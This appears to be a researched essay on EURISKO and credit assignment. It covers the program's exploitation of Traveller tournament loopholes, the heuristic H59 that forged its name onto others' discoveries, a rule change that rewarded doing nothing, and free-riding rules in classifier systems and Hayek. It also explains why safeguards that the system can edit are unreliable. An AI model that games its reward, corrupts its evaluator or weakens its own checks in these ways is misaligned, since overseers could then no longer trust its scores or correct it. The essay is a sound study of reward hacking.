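EURISKO had more success with Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament form of Traveller. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters for features such as armour, engines, fuel and weapons, each with around ten possible values. The better-designed fleet usually won, and tactics mattered little once the fleets met.

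Lenat entered 146 units by hand to describe the game and added three heuristics for running simulated battles. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one huge gun. The game's publishers had reached a similar design with their own mathematical model, and most human entrants built something like it.

EURISKO mutated the fleet and set the new version against the old in battles lasting two to 30 minutes. It then listed the differences between the fleets and wrote several possible rules that would each have favoured the winner. If more than one rule fitted the recorded battles, EURISKO built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. The surviving rules guided later mutations. By 1982 this work had taken 1,300 processor hours.

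EURISKO's most general finding was that designs should be nearly, but not quite, extreme. Its 1981 fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles. In a typical battle, the enemy's 20 large ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange and lost five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one.

The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. EURISKO had found it by accident, when the only survivor of a beaten fleet was a lifeboat that enemy fire kept missing. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew, repaired themselves and started again. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

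This was the first time Lenat had played the game. He overstated the result when he described EURISKO as the top-ranked player in the United States. *Note to Self* (2025), a wargamer's reconstruction of the events, lists two other tournaments that year, with different winners and no play-off. The runner-up in Lenat's tournament also had a heavily armoured fleet, so at least one person had found the central idea without EURISKO.

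The organisers took the loopholes seriously enough to draft new rules. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) proposed giving every ship some chance of being hit, abolishing repairs during battle, and stopping designers from buying single weapons merely to absorb damage. EURISKO's ships carried a single laser for this purpose, but the draft describes the practice as common among designers.

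Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for the 1982 tournament came out only a week or so beforehand. Many of EURISKO's designs were now illegal or useless, but its more general heuristics still worked. One of them, which advised going nearly to extremes, quickly produced a ship with almost no defence, and this time most of the fleet was fast and unarmoured. EURISKO won again. This is better evidence of learning than the first win, because heuristics drawn from one version of the game had helped in another. The organisers then asked Lenat not to return.

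### When is exploiting a loophole a success?

One loophole came from the rule that a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. According to Lenat, EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight normally.

It is unclear which fleet used this trick. In the 1981 listing that Munn, Clark and colleagues reproduced in *HG Starships*, the main class has a crew of 131. No class is listed with a crew of 101, though one class's crew figure is blank. The 1982 fleet may have used the trick, but *Note to Self* could not find that fleet's design.

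Lenat acknowledged that EURISKO had found "unrealistic loopholes" rather than principles of naval design. This was fine for his purposes, because he wanted to win the tournament. Victory in simulated battles was a proxy for victory in real matches, and both followed the same rules, so a loophole that worked in the simulator would also work in the tournament.

If a navy had used the same program to design real ships, EURISKO would have recommended the same crew of 101, and its designs would have won the same victories in the simulator. But a shell does not reduce a real crew to the nearest power of ten. With the same code and the same scores, the program would have satisfied the proxy, winning in the simulator, without achieving the navy's aim of designing effective ships.

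Even a small change in the goal would have caused problems for the 1981 fleet. A player in *HG Starships* pointed out that none of its ships could make an interstellar jump without external fuel tanks. This didn't matter in a single tournament battle, but in a longer campaign an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw and wait for the fleet to run out of fuel.

The organisers' aim also differed from Lenat's, so a fleet could meet his aim without meeting theirs. They had designed a contest between the fleets they expected people to build, and Lenat wrote that they were "chagrined" when such a bizarre one won. Players still disagree about which of its designs should have been allowed. Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, considered the mass of armoured ships fair under the rules but thought a referee should ideally have disallowed the unhittable lifeboat.

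Lenat recognised that a program that experiments in a simulator can learn only what the simulator contains. He wrote that in a simulated world built on Newton's laws, such a program might rediscover Newton's physics but never Einstein's.

### The morning inspections

Lenat inspected EURISKO each morning, after about every 12 hours of machine time, which would amount to about a hundred inspections over the 1,300 hours. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked.

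Lenat was thus part of the evaluator. To last, a heuristic had to do well in EURISKO's tests and also satisfy Lenat, who knew what the program was for. A rule that gained Worth for a bad reason might survive one night, but Lenat could then see that it was doing no useful work and reject it. His inspections also favoured rules he could understand.

Lenat sometimes recognised good ideas that EURISKO had underrated. Fighters normally needed a larger ship to carry them into battle, but EURISKO found by chance a design that could get there by itself and then drop the extra equipment. Lenat wrote that the program underrated this powerful tactic, and he later gave it heuristics that he believed would have rated the design highly.

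Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit for the Traveller tournament win was a personal estimate. He credited EURISKO with all the innovative designs, and himself with seeing the value of some of them and catching errors. He thought the program would eventually have corrected the errors on its own, but only after wasting "inordinate amounts of time". He did not report any Traveller runs without his inspections, which could have tested this.

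People intervened in the other projects too. Lenat tidied up the number theory concepts that EURISKO discovered, replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one. In the microchip work, the Stanford engineer James Gibbons decided that the program was working at too low a level of detail, and the team moved it to a higher one.

The 1981 report says that in very long runs, EURISKO invented ways of entering infinite loops. In one kind of loop, a mutant heuristic changed the situation so that it would soon be triggered again. Lenat was then spending much of his time on ways for the program to detect such loops, break out of them, and write heuristics that would have prevented them.

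## What were EURISKO's parasitic heuristics, and how good is the evidence?

An infinite loop is fairly easy to recognise because the program stops making progress, but a useless rule with a high Worth is harder to spot because it looks like a success. Lenat described one such rule, H59, in a single paragraph of his 1983 paper, and it became one of the best-known stories about EURISKO. He and others reported several more failures, but only some changed what the program was promoting, and the rest were closer to ordinary bugs.

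### How H59 reached 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote for itself, and its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but couldn't see what it was doing so well. By monitoring it, they found that whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

H59 was a parasite because it gained credit from discoveries that other rules had made. It also corrupted the evaluator, without changing any score directly, by falsifying the list of discoverers that EURISKO used to assign rewards. The conjectures kept the Worth they had earned, and EURISKO rewarded the listed discoverers as before.

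A rule needed no special powers to do this. A run that Lenat (1981) logged on 20 March shows that EURISKO's rules normally signed their own work. One of them, H1, proposed tasks to specialise anything that was only sometimes useful. Its code for proposing a task included this piece:

```
(LIST (QUOTE CreditTo) (QUOTE H1))
```

Each task that H1 proposed carried the label "CreditTo H1". If a second rule, H3, then chose which slot to change, the label became "CreditTo H3 H1", so several rules could receive credit for one result. The name H1 was written in H1's own code, which EURISKO could edit like any other code.

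The log contains a small example of misassigned credit. EURISKO applied H1 to itself and produced five edited copies, H1-1 to H1-5. Each copy later proposed a task, and four of the tasks credited the copy that had proposed them. But the editing had accidentally left the name H1 in the code of H1-2, so the task that H1-2 apparently proposed credited H1 instead.

Lenat did not explain which edit produced H59. One guess is that EURISKO copied a rule that did some work and then added the rule's name to the result, and that later edits removed the steps that did the work but kept the step that added the name.

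### An illustration with invented numbers

Lenat's paper gives no formula for updating Worth, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Three working rules each make one conjecture per round for 20 rounds. Every rule starts with a Worth of 500. A successful conjecture earns 20 points, and a failed one lowers its creator's Worth by 10. A fourth rule makes no conjectures but signs all the successful ones. The last three columns show each rule's final Worth under three ways of handling the extra signature.

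| Rule | Successes | Failures | Each name gets 20 points | The names share 20 points | The parasite's name replaces the creator's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 660 | 540 | 420 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| C | 8 | 12 | 540 | 460 | 380 |
| Parasite | 0 (signs 30) | 0 | 999 (the cap) | 800 | 999 (the cap) |

If each name gets the full 20 points, the working rules score as they would without the parasite. The parasite still overtakes them all, reaching 999 in the 17th round, because it collects the points from every rule's gains and takes none of the losses. If the names share the points, the parasite rises more slowly, but rule C loses Worth for work that would otherwise have gained it 40 points. If the parasite's name replaces the creator's, even the best working rule declines.

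In March 1981, EURISKO had a heuristic called H2 that deleted rules that had created "lots of garbage" once their Worth had fallen to 175 or below. In the last version of the example, rule C would reach that level after about 55 rounds. H2 would probably not have caught H59, because it looked for rules whose results had never been used, and H59 was added as a creator only to conjectures that EURISKO already rated highly.

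False credit could also distort other ratings. When several rules applied to a task, EURISKO could choose between them by their Worth. In the version that Lenat logged, H1's Worth also affected the Worth of each conjecture it made. EURISKO averaged H1's Worth with that of the concept under study, then averaged the result with a figure based on how often the concept had led to something good. If these were plain averages, raising H1's Worth from 500 to 999 through false credit would have added about 125 points to every conjecture it made. Those conjectures would then have been rated as better discoveries and brought more credit to the rules listed as their creators.

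### The protected meta-level

Lenat found this kind of cheating "particularly difficult" to prevent. EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, so they could have edited any rule added to check the signatures and remove the names of rules that had not helped to make a conjecture. An edit could have narrowed the conditions under which the check ran, or lowered its Worth so that it seldom ran.

EURISKO made both sorts of edit to copies of H1 in the March log. One copy had a stricter test of relevance, and others had a Worth of 291 or 127, compared with just over 700 for the original. In a run nine days later, EURISKO copied a rule with a Worth of 150 and raised the copy's Worth to 814. Another rule immediately deleted the copy, but only because the copy was otherwise too similar to the original.

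The check would remove parasites' false credit as long as it worked, but a random edit could weaken it, even if no rule was designed to do so. Parasites would then gain Worth again, and EURISKO would treat them as its best rules. A second check to guard the first would have the same weakness, because rules could edit it too.

Lenat wrote that the rules "would have access" to any safeguards, which explains why editable safeguards are unreliable. He did not report that a rule had ever disabled one.

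Lenat eventually added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was an exception to EURISKO's usual design, in which rules could work on everything, including themselves.

Lenat did not describe what the protected code contained. Protecting only the formula for Worth would not have stopped H59, because the formula could work correctly and still reward a rule falsely listed as a discoverer. The protected code would also have needed to control the list of discoverers, for example by recording which rules had actually contributed to each conjecture and blocking later changes. Even then, a rule could have gained Worth by making many conjectures that EURISKO overrated, because the list would correctly name it as their discoverer.

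### The rule against machine-made heuristics

Lenat called his second example "even stranger". During what he described as a daring but ill-advised experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it early on, which solved the problem.

This rule interfered with evaluation because it judged heuristics by who had made them rather than by how well they worked. It was not a parasite, since it did not assign itself credit. If it had survived, EURISKO would have lost its own discoveries and kept the rules that people had typed in. That would have defeated the purpose of the project, mainly by destroying what the program had learned, but it would not have given EURISKO a different goal.

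The escape was partly luck. If EURISKO had held 21 machine-made heuristics, including this one, and deleted them in random order, on average it would have deleted ten others before reaching this one. A version of the rule that exempted itself would have deleted all twenty others, unless Lenat had caught it at a morning inspection.

### Loops and multiplying copies

According to Johnson, the mutant heuristics that kept triggering themselves did little else. Such a rule is a parasite on processor time even if its Worth never rises. It can keep running without corrupting a score or exploiting a poorly designed one, because each run triggers the next.

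The March log shows a milder problem of this sort. After H1 had produced its five copies, EURISKO returned to H1, and each of the six rules added a nearly identical task to the agenda to specialise it. By task 166, the copies were numbered up to H1-17. Many of their differences were trivial. One copy had lost a word from its English description, and another printed its messages at a different level of detail.

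H1's Worth rose from 705 to 707 during this second round of copying. The log contains no explanation for the increase, and two points matter little, but H1 and its copies were producing only more variants of H1 at the time. This fits the description of growth that serves no aim, although some of the copies might have proved useful in a longer run.

Some loops came from ordinary programming mistakes. The same run got stuck at task 118 in a function that checked whether a list contained any item twice. The function looked for the first item in the rest of the list, then called itself on the rest, but it had no instruction to stop at the end. Lenat interrupted the program, typed in the missing condition and continued. So when EURISKO got stuck overnight, the cause could have been either a mutant rule or a programming mistake, and telling which would require a log or the code itself.

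### Edits that were fast but dangerous

EURISKO used a sensible heuristic in its experiments on Lisp code. If one function could often do the work of another and used fewer resources, EURISKO should substitute it wherever possible.

The experiments produced at least one real discovery. EURISKO found that running the quick EQ test before the slower EQUAL test made EQUAL faster. This surprised Lenat. The cause was a bug in Interlisp-D, the version of Lisp in use, and programmers then fixed it.

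Another substitution replaced APPEND with NCONC. Both functions join two lists, but APPEND leaves the first list alone, while NCONC changes it:

```
(setq a (list 1 2))
(append a (list 3 4))  ; gives (1 2 3 4); a is still (1 2)
(nconc a (list 3 4))   ; gives (1 2 3 4); a is now (1 2 3 4)
```

NCONC is faster because it makes no copy. But any other part of the program that relies on the list "a" will now get four items instead of two.

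The weak point in the heuristic was the word "often". Time saved is easy to measure, but a function that can often replace another may still give wrong results in some places. These edits improved speed, which was only a proxy for the real aim, and failed to produce a program that was both fast and correct. EURISKO did learn something from them, defining a class of Lisp functions that were fast but dangerous.

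EURISKO did more damage when it overwrote Lisp's atoms, and Lenat wrote that this was hard to prevent once the program could do it. But he did not report that the overwriting improved any score, so it looks like an ordinary bug, made worse because EURISKO could alter the system it was running on.

### Doing nothing, without error

Lenat recalled another case much later, in a 1998 book edited by David Stork. Yuxi Liu quotes the recollection in *Cyc*, a 2025 essay on Lenat's career that draws on archival research. Lenat said he would often find EURISKO "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and then met this standard by doing nothing for the rest of the night. To forbid this, Lenat added a heuristic that EURISKO could not modify.

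This is the closest of the reported cases to a change of goal in the everyday sense. H59 falsified the record of which heuristics had met EURISKO's standards, whereas here the program changed the standards themselves. It also counts as corrupting the evaluator, because the new ratings no longer reflected what Lenat wanted.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for H59. The 1983 paper has a passage on strange bugs but does not mention this one, though Lenat later remembered it as happening often. The unmodifiable heuristic may have been part of the protected meta-level. Lenat may also have been remembering the same repair but connecting it with a different bug.

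### Two accounts of the same rule

Johnson described the self-crediting rule in 1984, after interviewing Lenat, but did not give its number. In his version, Lenat noticed that the rule's Worth kept rising, but the rule turned out to do nothing useful. It searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots.

Lenat had written that the rule added its name to conjectures, while Johnson wrote that it added its name to concepts. The difference matters little, because EURISKO stored each conjecture, like other concepts, as a unit with its own Worth.

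A more important question is whether H59 added its name to those of the real discoverers or replaced them. The MyCreator slots that Lenat printed in 1983 each hold a single name. If H59 wrote its name there, it may have erased the true creator's name, and useful rules would have lost credit, as in the last column of the table. Lenat's phrase "one of the discoverers" implies that the other names stayed. The March log supports his version because its credit labels could hold several names, but EURISKO's format may have changed before H59 appeared. Johnson had already explained the MyCreator slot to his readers, so he may have used it to simplify the story.

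Johnson ended his article by writing that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". This suggests that the heuristic improved its method through experience, which neither account shows. H59 may have behaved the same way from the moment EURISKO wrote it, while its score rose because the reward system kept giving it credit.

Johnson also did not mention the protected code, so his readers would not have known that the problem led Lenat to change the program's design. Liu quotes Lenat's 1983 description of H59 and the meta-level at length but adds no evidence about either.

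### A single witness

All the accounts of H59 come from Lenat, directly or indirectly. He wrote that "we" examined the rule but did not name anyone else who saw it. His 1983 paper gives precise details about some other units. For example, it dates the creation of the energy gun's unit to 16:19:46 on 4 June 1981. But it gives no date or code for H59 and does not say which rule produced it.

The rule's number, H59, hints at its date. Lenat gave the numbers H61, H62 and H63 to the three heuristics he added for Traveller. If he numbered rules in order, H59 probably appeared shortly before them, around the spring of 1981. The name is slightly odd for a machine-made rule, because EURISKO was giving its creations names like H1-1 in March. Lenat may have renamed the rule or changed the naming system.

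Lenat published neither EURISKO's source code nor its logs, and Liu knows of only one attempt to reimplement the program, which was Haase's.

Ritchie and Hanna questioned whether AM worked as Lenat described, so his account of EURISKO also calls for some caution. But he had little reason to exaggerate about H59, because it was a failure, and he used it to explain why he had restricted what EURISKO could change. The March log also supports his account indirectly. Rules recorded their own names on what they produced, those names were stored in editable code, and at least one edit apparently gave credit to the wrong rule. A program that kept making such edits and rewarding the results could well have produced a rule like H59.

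The story is therefore probably true in outline. It is much less clear how long H59 survived, how many similar rules appeared, or whether any of them affected EURISKO's discoveries. Lenat's reference to a "generic type" of cheating suggests that he thought the problem went beyond one rule, but he described no other example.

### The recovered source code

Lenat said in later years that he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. In November 2023, White_Flame searched for the AM file names listed in Lenat's thesis and found Lenat's directories in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI computer. The EURISKO files were there too, mixed with files about Traveller. Liu wonders whether Lenat lied about losing the code to protect it, but the find does not show that Lenat knew these copies existed.

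White_Flame reports that a user called seveno4 later ran EURISKO in Medley "with almost no changes". According to the instructions published with Lenat's code, the user compiles and loads a file called EUR, then starts the program with a number from 0 to 100 that controls how much it prints. In the March 1981 log, Lenat loads a file of the same name and changes a similar setting, so the recovered program is probably a close relative of the one that produced the log.

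White_Flame described the code as dense and often uncommented, and thought it might be complete. A search found no published analysis that establishes whether the surviving version contains H59, the rule for crediting discoverers, or the protected meta-level. The log shows the credit labels and part of H2, but not how EURISKO calculated a discoverer's reward.

If H59 is missing from the recovered files, that would not disprove the story. EURISKO created such rules while it ran, so H59 might have existed only in a saved copy of the program's memory. H59 and the protected code may also have been added after the surviving source was written, in later versions on Lenat's Xerox machines.

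Running the program again would provide better evidence. A researcher could record which rules were active when each new unit appeared, then compare them with the names that received credit. Finding another self-crediting rule over many long runs would confirm that EURISKO could produce one without deliberate help. Failure to find one would be weaker evidence, because the edits were partly random and nobody can reproduce Lenat's morning decisions about which rules to remove or reward.

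## Do other systems that share out credit grow parasites?

H59 could take credit for other rules' discoveries only because EURISKO's rules had access to the records of which rule had discovered what. Most learning programs don't give their rules this access. If useless parts also gain credit in those programs, then H59 was an unusual case of a common problem.

### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg was a medical student when he tried to make a computer find its own programs. He ran the experiment on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1957, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958). The 704 simulated a very simple computer called Herman, which Friedberg connected to a "teacher" and a "learner".

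Herman's programs had 64 instructions. A typical task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The machine ran a program, recorded whether it succeeded, and made the instructions of successful programs more likely to appear again in the same positions. In his 1958 paper, Friedberg described this as choosing, for each position, the instruction "most often associated with a successful result".

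Under this method, every instruction in a successful program gets the same credit. If five instructions compute the answer and the other 59 do nothing relevant, all 64 get credit. A useful instruction also gets no credit whenever one of the other 63 spoils the result.

The machine learned a few extremely simple tasks, but it took about 1,000 times as long as random guessing would have. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was "not satisfied" with how it had succeeded. He compared his progress to that of the first person who noticed paper sticking to a comb, an early step toward the discovery of radio.

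The machine was slow partly because it changed only one instruction at a time. Nearly all programs fail at a given task, and a failure doesn't show how close the program came to succeeding. The machine therefore spent long periods trying slight variations of programs that didn't work, whereas random guessing would have kept trying unrelated ones.

Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, changed the procedure and gave the machine some useful starting instructions. With these changes, it did only a little worse than chance. They also ran versions without the scoring mechanism and concluded from the comparison that grading individual instructions could help.

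Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed in 1961. He thought the changes had only made the search more random, bringing it closer to chance, and he wanted to see better-than-chance results before crediting the learning mechanism. The machine did succeed when the researchers split problems into parts and had it solve them one by one, but that demonstration used no reinforcement. Minsky blamed credit assignment. Instructions work in groups, such as subroutines, so he did not expect rewarding them individually to work well.

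Friedberg's useless instructions could easily keep their places in the program, but they were not full parasites. Each instruction competed only for its own position, so a useless one could not multiply.

### Rules that bid for the right to act

In Holland's classifier systems, each classifier is an if-then rule with a strength, a number that measures its success. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) gives a simplified version in which one rule acts at a time. A typical rule is "00000##1: go straight", where each # matches 0 or 1, so the rule applies in states 1, 3, 5 and 7.

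Each rule that applies to the current state bids a fixed fraction of its strength, and its chance of winning is proportional to its bid. The winning rule acts. Reward may come only after a long series of actions, so the system needs a way to credit the rules that acted early.

Holland's answer was the bucket brigade, named after a line of people passing buckets of water to a fire. Each winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it and so set the stage for it. The last rule in the chain receives the reward. A rule's strength changes like this each time it acts:

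```
bid          = b × old strength
new strength = old strength − bid + income
```

The income is either the next rule's bid or a payment from outside. If b is 0.1, a rule with a strength of 100 bids 10, and an income of 50 brings it to 140. If the income stays at 50, the strength climbs toward 500, where the bid equals the income. Grefenstette proved that once a chain settles, all its rules have the same strength, so the first rule earns as much as the last. Updating a rule requires no information about other rules except its neighbours in the chain.

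### A free rider among three rules

In many classifier systems, several rules can act at once, which makes free riding easy. Suppose a simulated animal gets a reward of 60 for opening a box and taking the food inside. A rule called Open opens the box and posts a message. A second rule, Take, responds to that message by taking the food, and passes its bid to Open. A third rule, Buzz, sounds a buzzer whenever the box is open, which achieves nothing. Open and Buzz react directly to the surroundings, so their bids go to no other rule.

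The system divides the reward equally among the rules active when it arrives. Take gets all 60 without Buzz, but only 30 when Buzz is there to get the other 30. All the rules start at 100, and b is 0.1.

| Rewards so far | Open (no Buzz) | Take (no Buzz) | Open (with Buzz) | Take (with Buzz) | Buzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
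| 10 | 232 | 426 | 153 | 230 | 230 |
| 50 | 583 | 597 | 293 | 299 | 299 |
| Long run | 600 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Buzz ends up as strong as the two rules that do the work, so it is equally likely to have offspring. A second buzzing rule would cut each rule's share to 20 and each rule's strength to 200.

The loss of strength can also change what the animal does. Suppose a rule called Wander competes with Open and reliably earns a smaller reward, which gives it a strength of 400. Open wins 60% of their contests without Buzz but only 43% with Buzz, so the animal walks away from the better meal more often.

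Buzz would profit even if it did harm. If the noise cut the reward from 60 to 50, Buzz would still collect 25 each time. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes this as a tragedy of the commons, in which any rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, whatever its action does to the system.

Some systems tax their rules to discourage parasites. Lecture notes from the University of Nevada, Reno describe a tax that takes a fixed share of each rule's strength at every step, with the comment "no freeloading". Such a tax wears down rules that have no income. But Buzz has the same income as Take, so adding a 2% tax to the 10% bid would lower the strength of both from 300 to 250.

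### Paying for a blunder

Free riding can also occur when only one rule acts at a time. Grefenstette showed this with a small example that he compared to the end of a game of Othello. From one starting position, three moves led to a big win worth 1,000. From the other, the program had to choose between a safe move, which led to a narrow win worth 300, and a blunder. After the blunder, the only rule that applied was the one that made the winning move in the games worth 1,000, but here that move lost and earned a reward of 0.

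After 1,000 games under the bucket brigade, the blunder had a strength of 644 and the safe move had 300. The finishing rule passed its bid to whichever rule had acted before it, and large rewards in other games kept its own strength high. The blunder therefore gained strength from games in which it had played no part. At those strengths, it would win about two-thirds of its contests with the safe move. The program averaged a reward of 526 per game, out of a possible 650.

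Grefenstette compared this with an older method, profit sharing, which gives every rule that acted during the game a fraction of the final reward once the game ends. Under profit sharing, the blunder's strength fell to 4 and the average reward rose to 628. But the method gives a pointless move in a won game as much credit as a brilliant one.

The example fitted Westerdale's earlier observation, from 1985, that the bucket brigade rewards subgoals. A rule gets credit for reaching a state where a successful rule can act, whether or not that successful rule will succeed there. Minsky had warned of the general danger in 1961. He discussed machines that learn to reward themselves for reaching situations that had led to reward in the past, and said the values of such a machine might drift until they no longer served it well.

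In a larger test, with eight moves per game and a maximum reward of 1,000, the bucket brigade averaged 468 and profit sharing 632, compared with 250 for random moves. Grefenstette cautioned that these results depended on many settings that nobody yet knew how to tune. A system that scored whole lists of rules, rather than rewarding each rule separately, reached 724. His own program, RUDI, reached 943. It also bred whole lists, but it used profit sharing to choose moves and the bucket brigade only to work out which rules belonged together.

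### Rules that are too general

The finishing rule in the Othello example was over-general, meaning that its action was right in some of the states where it applied and wrong in others. Such rules can crowd out better ones. Tim Kovacs, in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, calls them the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems.

Suppose an animal visits two rooms equally often. In the large room, pulling a lever earns 1,000 and pressing a button earns nothing. In the small room, the button earns 100 and the lever earns nothing. A rule that pulls the lever in both rooms earns 500 on average. A rule that presses the button in the small room earns 100 every time, the maximum there, but the lever rule still outbids the button rule in that room by five to one.

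The trouble comes from the unequal rewards. If the right action earned 1,000 in both rooms, the button rule would have twice the strength of the lever rule and would usually win. Kovacs (2000), in *Strength or Accuracy?*, found that strong over-general rules depend on this kind of bias in the rewards. A designer could remove the bias from a one-step task like this one. But Kovacs also showed that every nontrivial task with several steps has such a bias, because the right action is worth more in some states than in others.

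The lever rule does useful work in the large room, so it is not a pure parasite. But the strength it earns there lets it block a better rule in the small room. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs blames over-general rules for the long-known failure of traditional systems to adapt well on some fairly simple tasks.

Stewart Wilson's XCS, described in *Classifier Fitness Based on Accuracy* (1995), dealt with the problem by changing what a rule had to do to have offspring. Each rule predicts the payoff it will receive, and its fitness depends on how accurate the prediction is, not on how large the payoff is. The lever rule can predict 500, but it always gets either 1,000 or nothing, so its fitness is low. The button rule predicts 100 and gets 100, so its fitness is high. XCS also breeds rules only with others that apply in the same situation, so small-room rules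 do not compete with large-room rules for offspring.

XCS even keeps rules that accurately predict failure. A rule that pulls the lever in the small room and predicts a payoff of 0 is perfectly accurate, and it helps the system avoid that action there. Wilson found that the population tended to form a complete map from situations and actions to payoffs, using rules as general as they could be without losing accuracy.

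Accuracy alone would not stop Buzz, because its income of 30 is perfectly predictable. XCS avoids this problem by choosing one action at a time. If XCS chose to sound the buzzer, no food would arrive, and Buzz would have to predict 0 to be accurate.

### Hayek and its property rights

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, thought these failures had an economic cause. In classifier systems, nobody clearly owned the reward, and rules could profit at one another's expense. He built a series of programs called Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which small programs called agents buy and sell control of the whole task. Baum and Durdanovic based the version they described in 2000 on three principles:

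- Some agent owns everything.
- Agents trade only voluntarily.
- Trades neither create nor destroy money.

At each step in Hayek, every agent works out what state its actions would lead to, estimates what that state is worth, and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, acts, collects any reward, and then sells control to the winner of the next auction. An owner can keep control by outbidding the other agents, which costs nothing because it pays itself. Agents also pay a small tax on computing time, and Hayek removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

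Under these rules, an idle agent can't profit. Suppose the current state is worth 40 to the next buyer. An agent that pays 40 for control and does nothing can resell control for only 40, so it loses a little to the tax. If it bids less than 40, it doesn't get control. To make money, it has to leave the task in a state worth more to the next buyer, and the money for those higher prices must come from the reward at the end.

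Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a block-stacking problem. The program had to copy a stack of coloured blocks using blocks scattered over three other stacks, moving one block at a time. It got a reward only if the copy was correct when it declared it had finished. The agents specialised. Some cleared wrong blocks away, about a thousand added blocks to the copy, and others declared the job done.

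Hayek solved nearly all problems with stacks of 100 blocks when it had a built-in function that counted the correct blocks at the bottom of the copy. In the best run, it solved almost 90% of those with 200 blocks. Without the function, it managed about 50 blocks. A neural network that Baum and Durdanovic trained on an easier version of the problem reached eight blocks with the function and four without it. Genetic programming reliably solved problems with only four or five blocks. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes an earlier version of Hayek that could also solve large problems but needed rewards for partial progress.

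To test the importance of property rights, Baum and Durdanovic changed one rule so that an agent's chance of winning an auction was proportional to its bid, as in some classifier systems. An owner could then lose control to an agent that had bid less. This version never solved a problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

The large drop has two possible causes. Random auctions misdirect payments during learning, as Baum and Durdanovic argued, but they also put the wrong agent in charge much of the time. If a solution takes 300 auctions and the right agent wins each with a probability of 99%, the whole sequence succeeds only about 5% of the time, even if every agent is excellent. Training with random auctions and then testing with the highest bidder always winning would separate the two causes.

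Baum and Durdanovic also tried breaking the rule that trades must conserve money. They found that the system learned to exploit any way of creating money without solving the hard problems. For example, if a buyer paid 20 and the seller received 40, two agents could grow rich by selling control back and forth without moving a block. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed, leaving agents that were essentially random.

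A further experiment came closer to EURISKO by letting agents write other agents. Each agent paid a tenth of its profits to its creator, who had to supply its starting capital. After a week, this version did 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced the agents' creations with random mutations, so the creators had learned something useful. But they used so much computing time that the system did no better overall than the simpler Hayek.

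Property rights protect agents from one another, but they do not ensure that the reward measures what people want. If the block-stacking program had rewarded a stack that only looked right from the front, Hayek's agents would have cooperated to build one.

*Economy of Minds*, by Qi, Qu and colleagues, recently revived Hayek's design using language models. Its agents share one fixed model but have different prompts, and each auction's winner pays its bid to the previous winner. The system replaces agents that run out of money with agents that have new prompts. On mathematics problems, a population of deliberately limited agents improved from 16% to 57%. Performance on financial research tasks rose from 45% to 60%, and removing the auctions made it worse. An added agent with access to every tool did not take over, because the specialists kept earning more. These results show that the payments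 help, but it is unclear from them how many free riders the payments keep out.

### Forged and honest records

H59's method depended on EURISKO's design, but living off other rules' work is possible in other systems too. Buzz and the blunder also gained strength from rewards they had done nothing to bring about. H59 falsified the record to get its credit, whereas the records for Buzz and the blunder were accurate, since Buzz was active when the food arrived and the blunder came just before a rule that often won.

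In all three cases, it was easier to claim credit than to earn it. Take had to perform the right action at the right time, but Buzz only had to get the time right. H59 only had to write its name in a slot. Random changes to rules will produce such shortcuts much more often than useful work, and selection then preserves the shortcuts. Hayek makes them expensive by requiring an agent to pay the market price for control before it can collect anything.

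The two kinds of parasite therefore need different remedies. Protected code can stop rules from forging records, but it would not stop Buzz, which never tampers with them. Hayek's auctions deal with free riders like Buzz, but they work only if the record of each agent's wealth is secure, because an agent that could edit its own balance could win every auction.

Honest parasites can also be harder to find. Lenat's team exposed H59 by watching what it did. The obvious test for a rule like Buzz is to remove it and see whether the reward falls, but this takes a separate trial for each rule and fails when rules can stand in for each other. If the animal had two identical copies of Take, removing either one would change nothing, so both would wrongly appear useless.

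## Why do evolved programs fill with useless code?

Friedberg's learning machine gave every instruction in a successful program the same credit, including the ones that did nothing. Genetic programming has a similar weakness, because its fitness function scores whole programs. A good program passes its useless code to its offspring along with the rest. In long runs without a size limit, useless code can fill more than 99% of a program.

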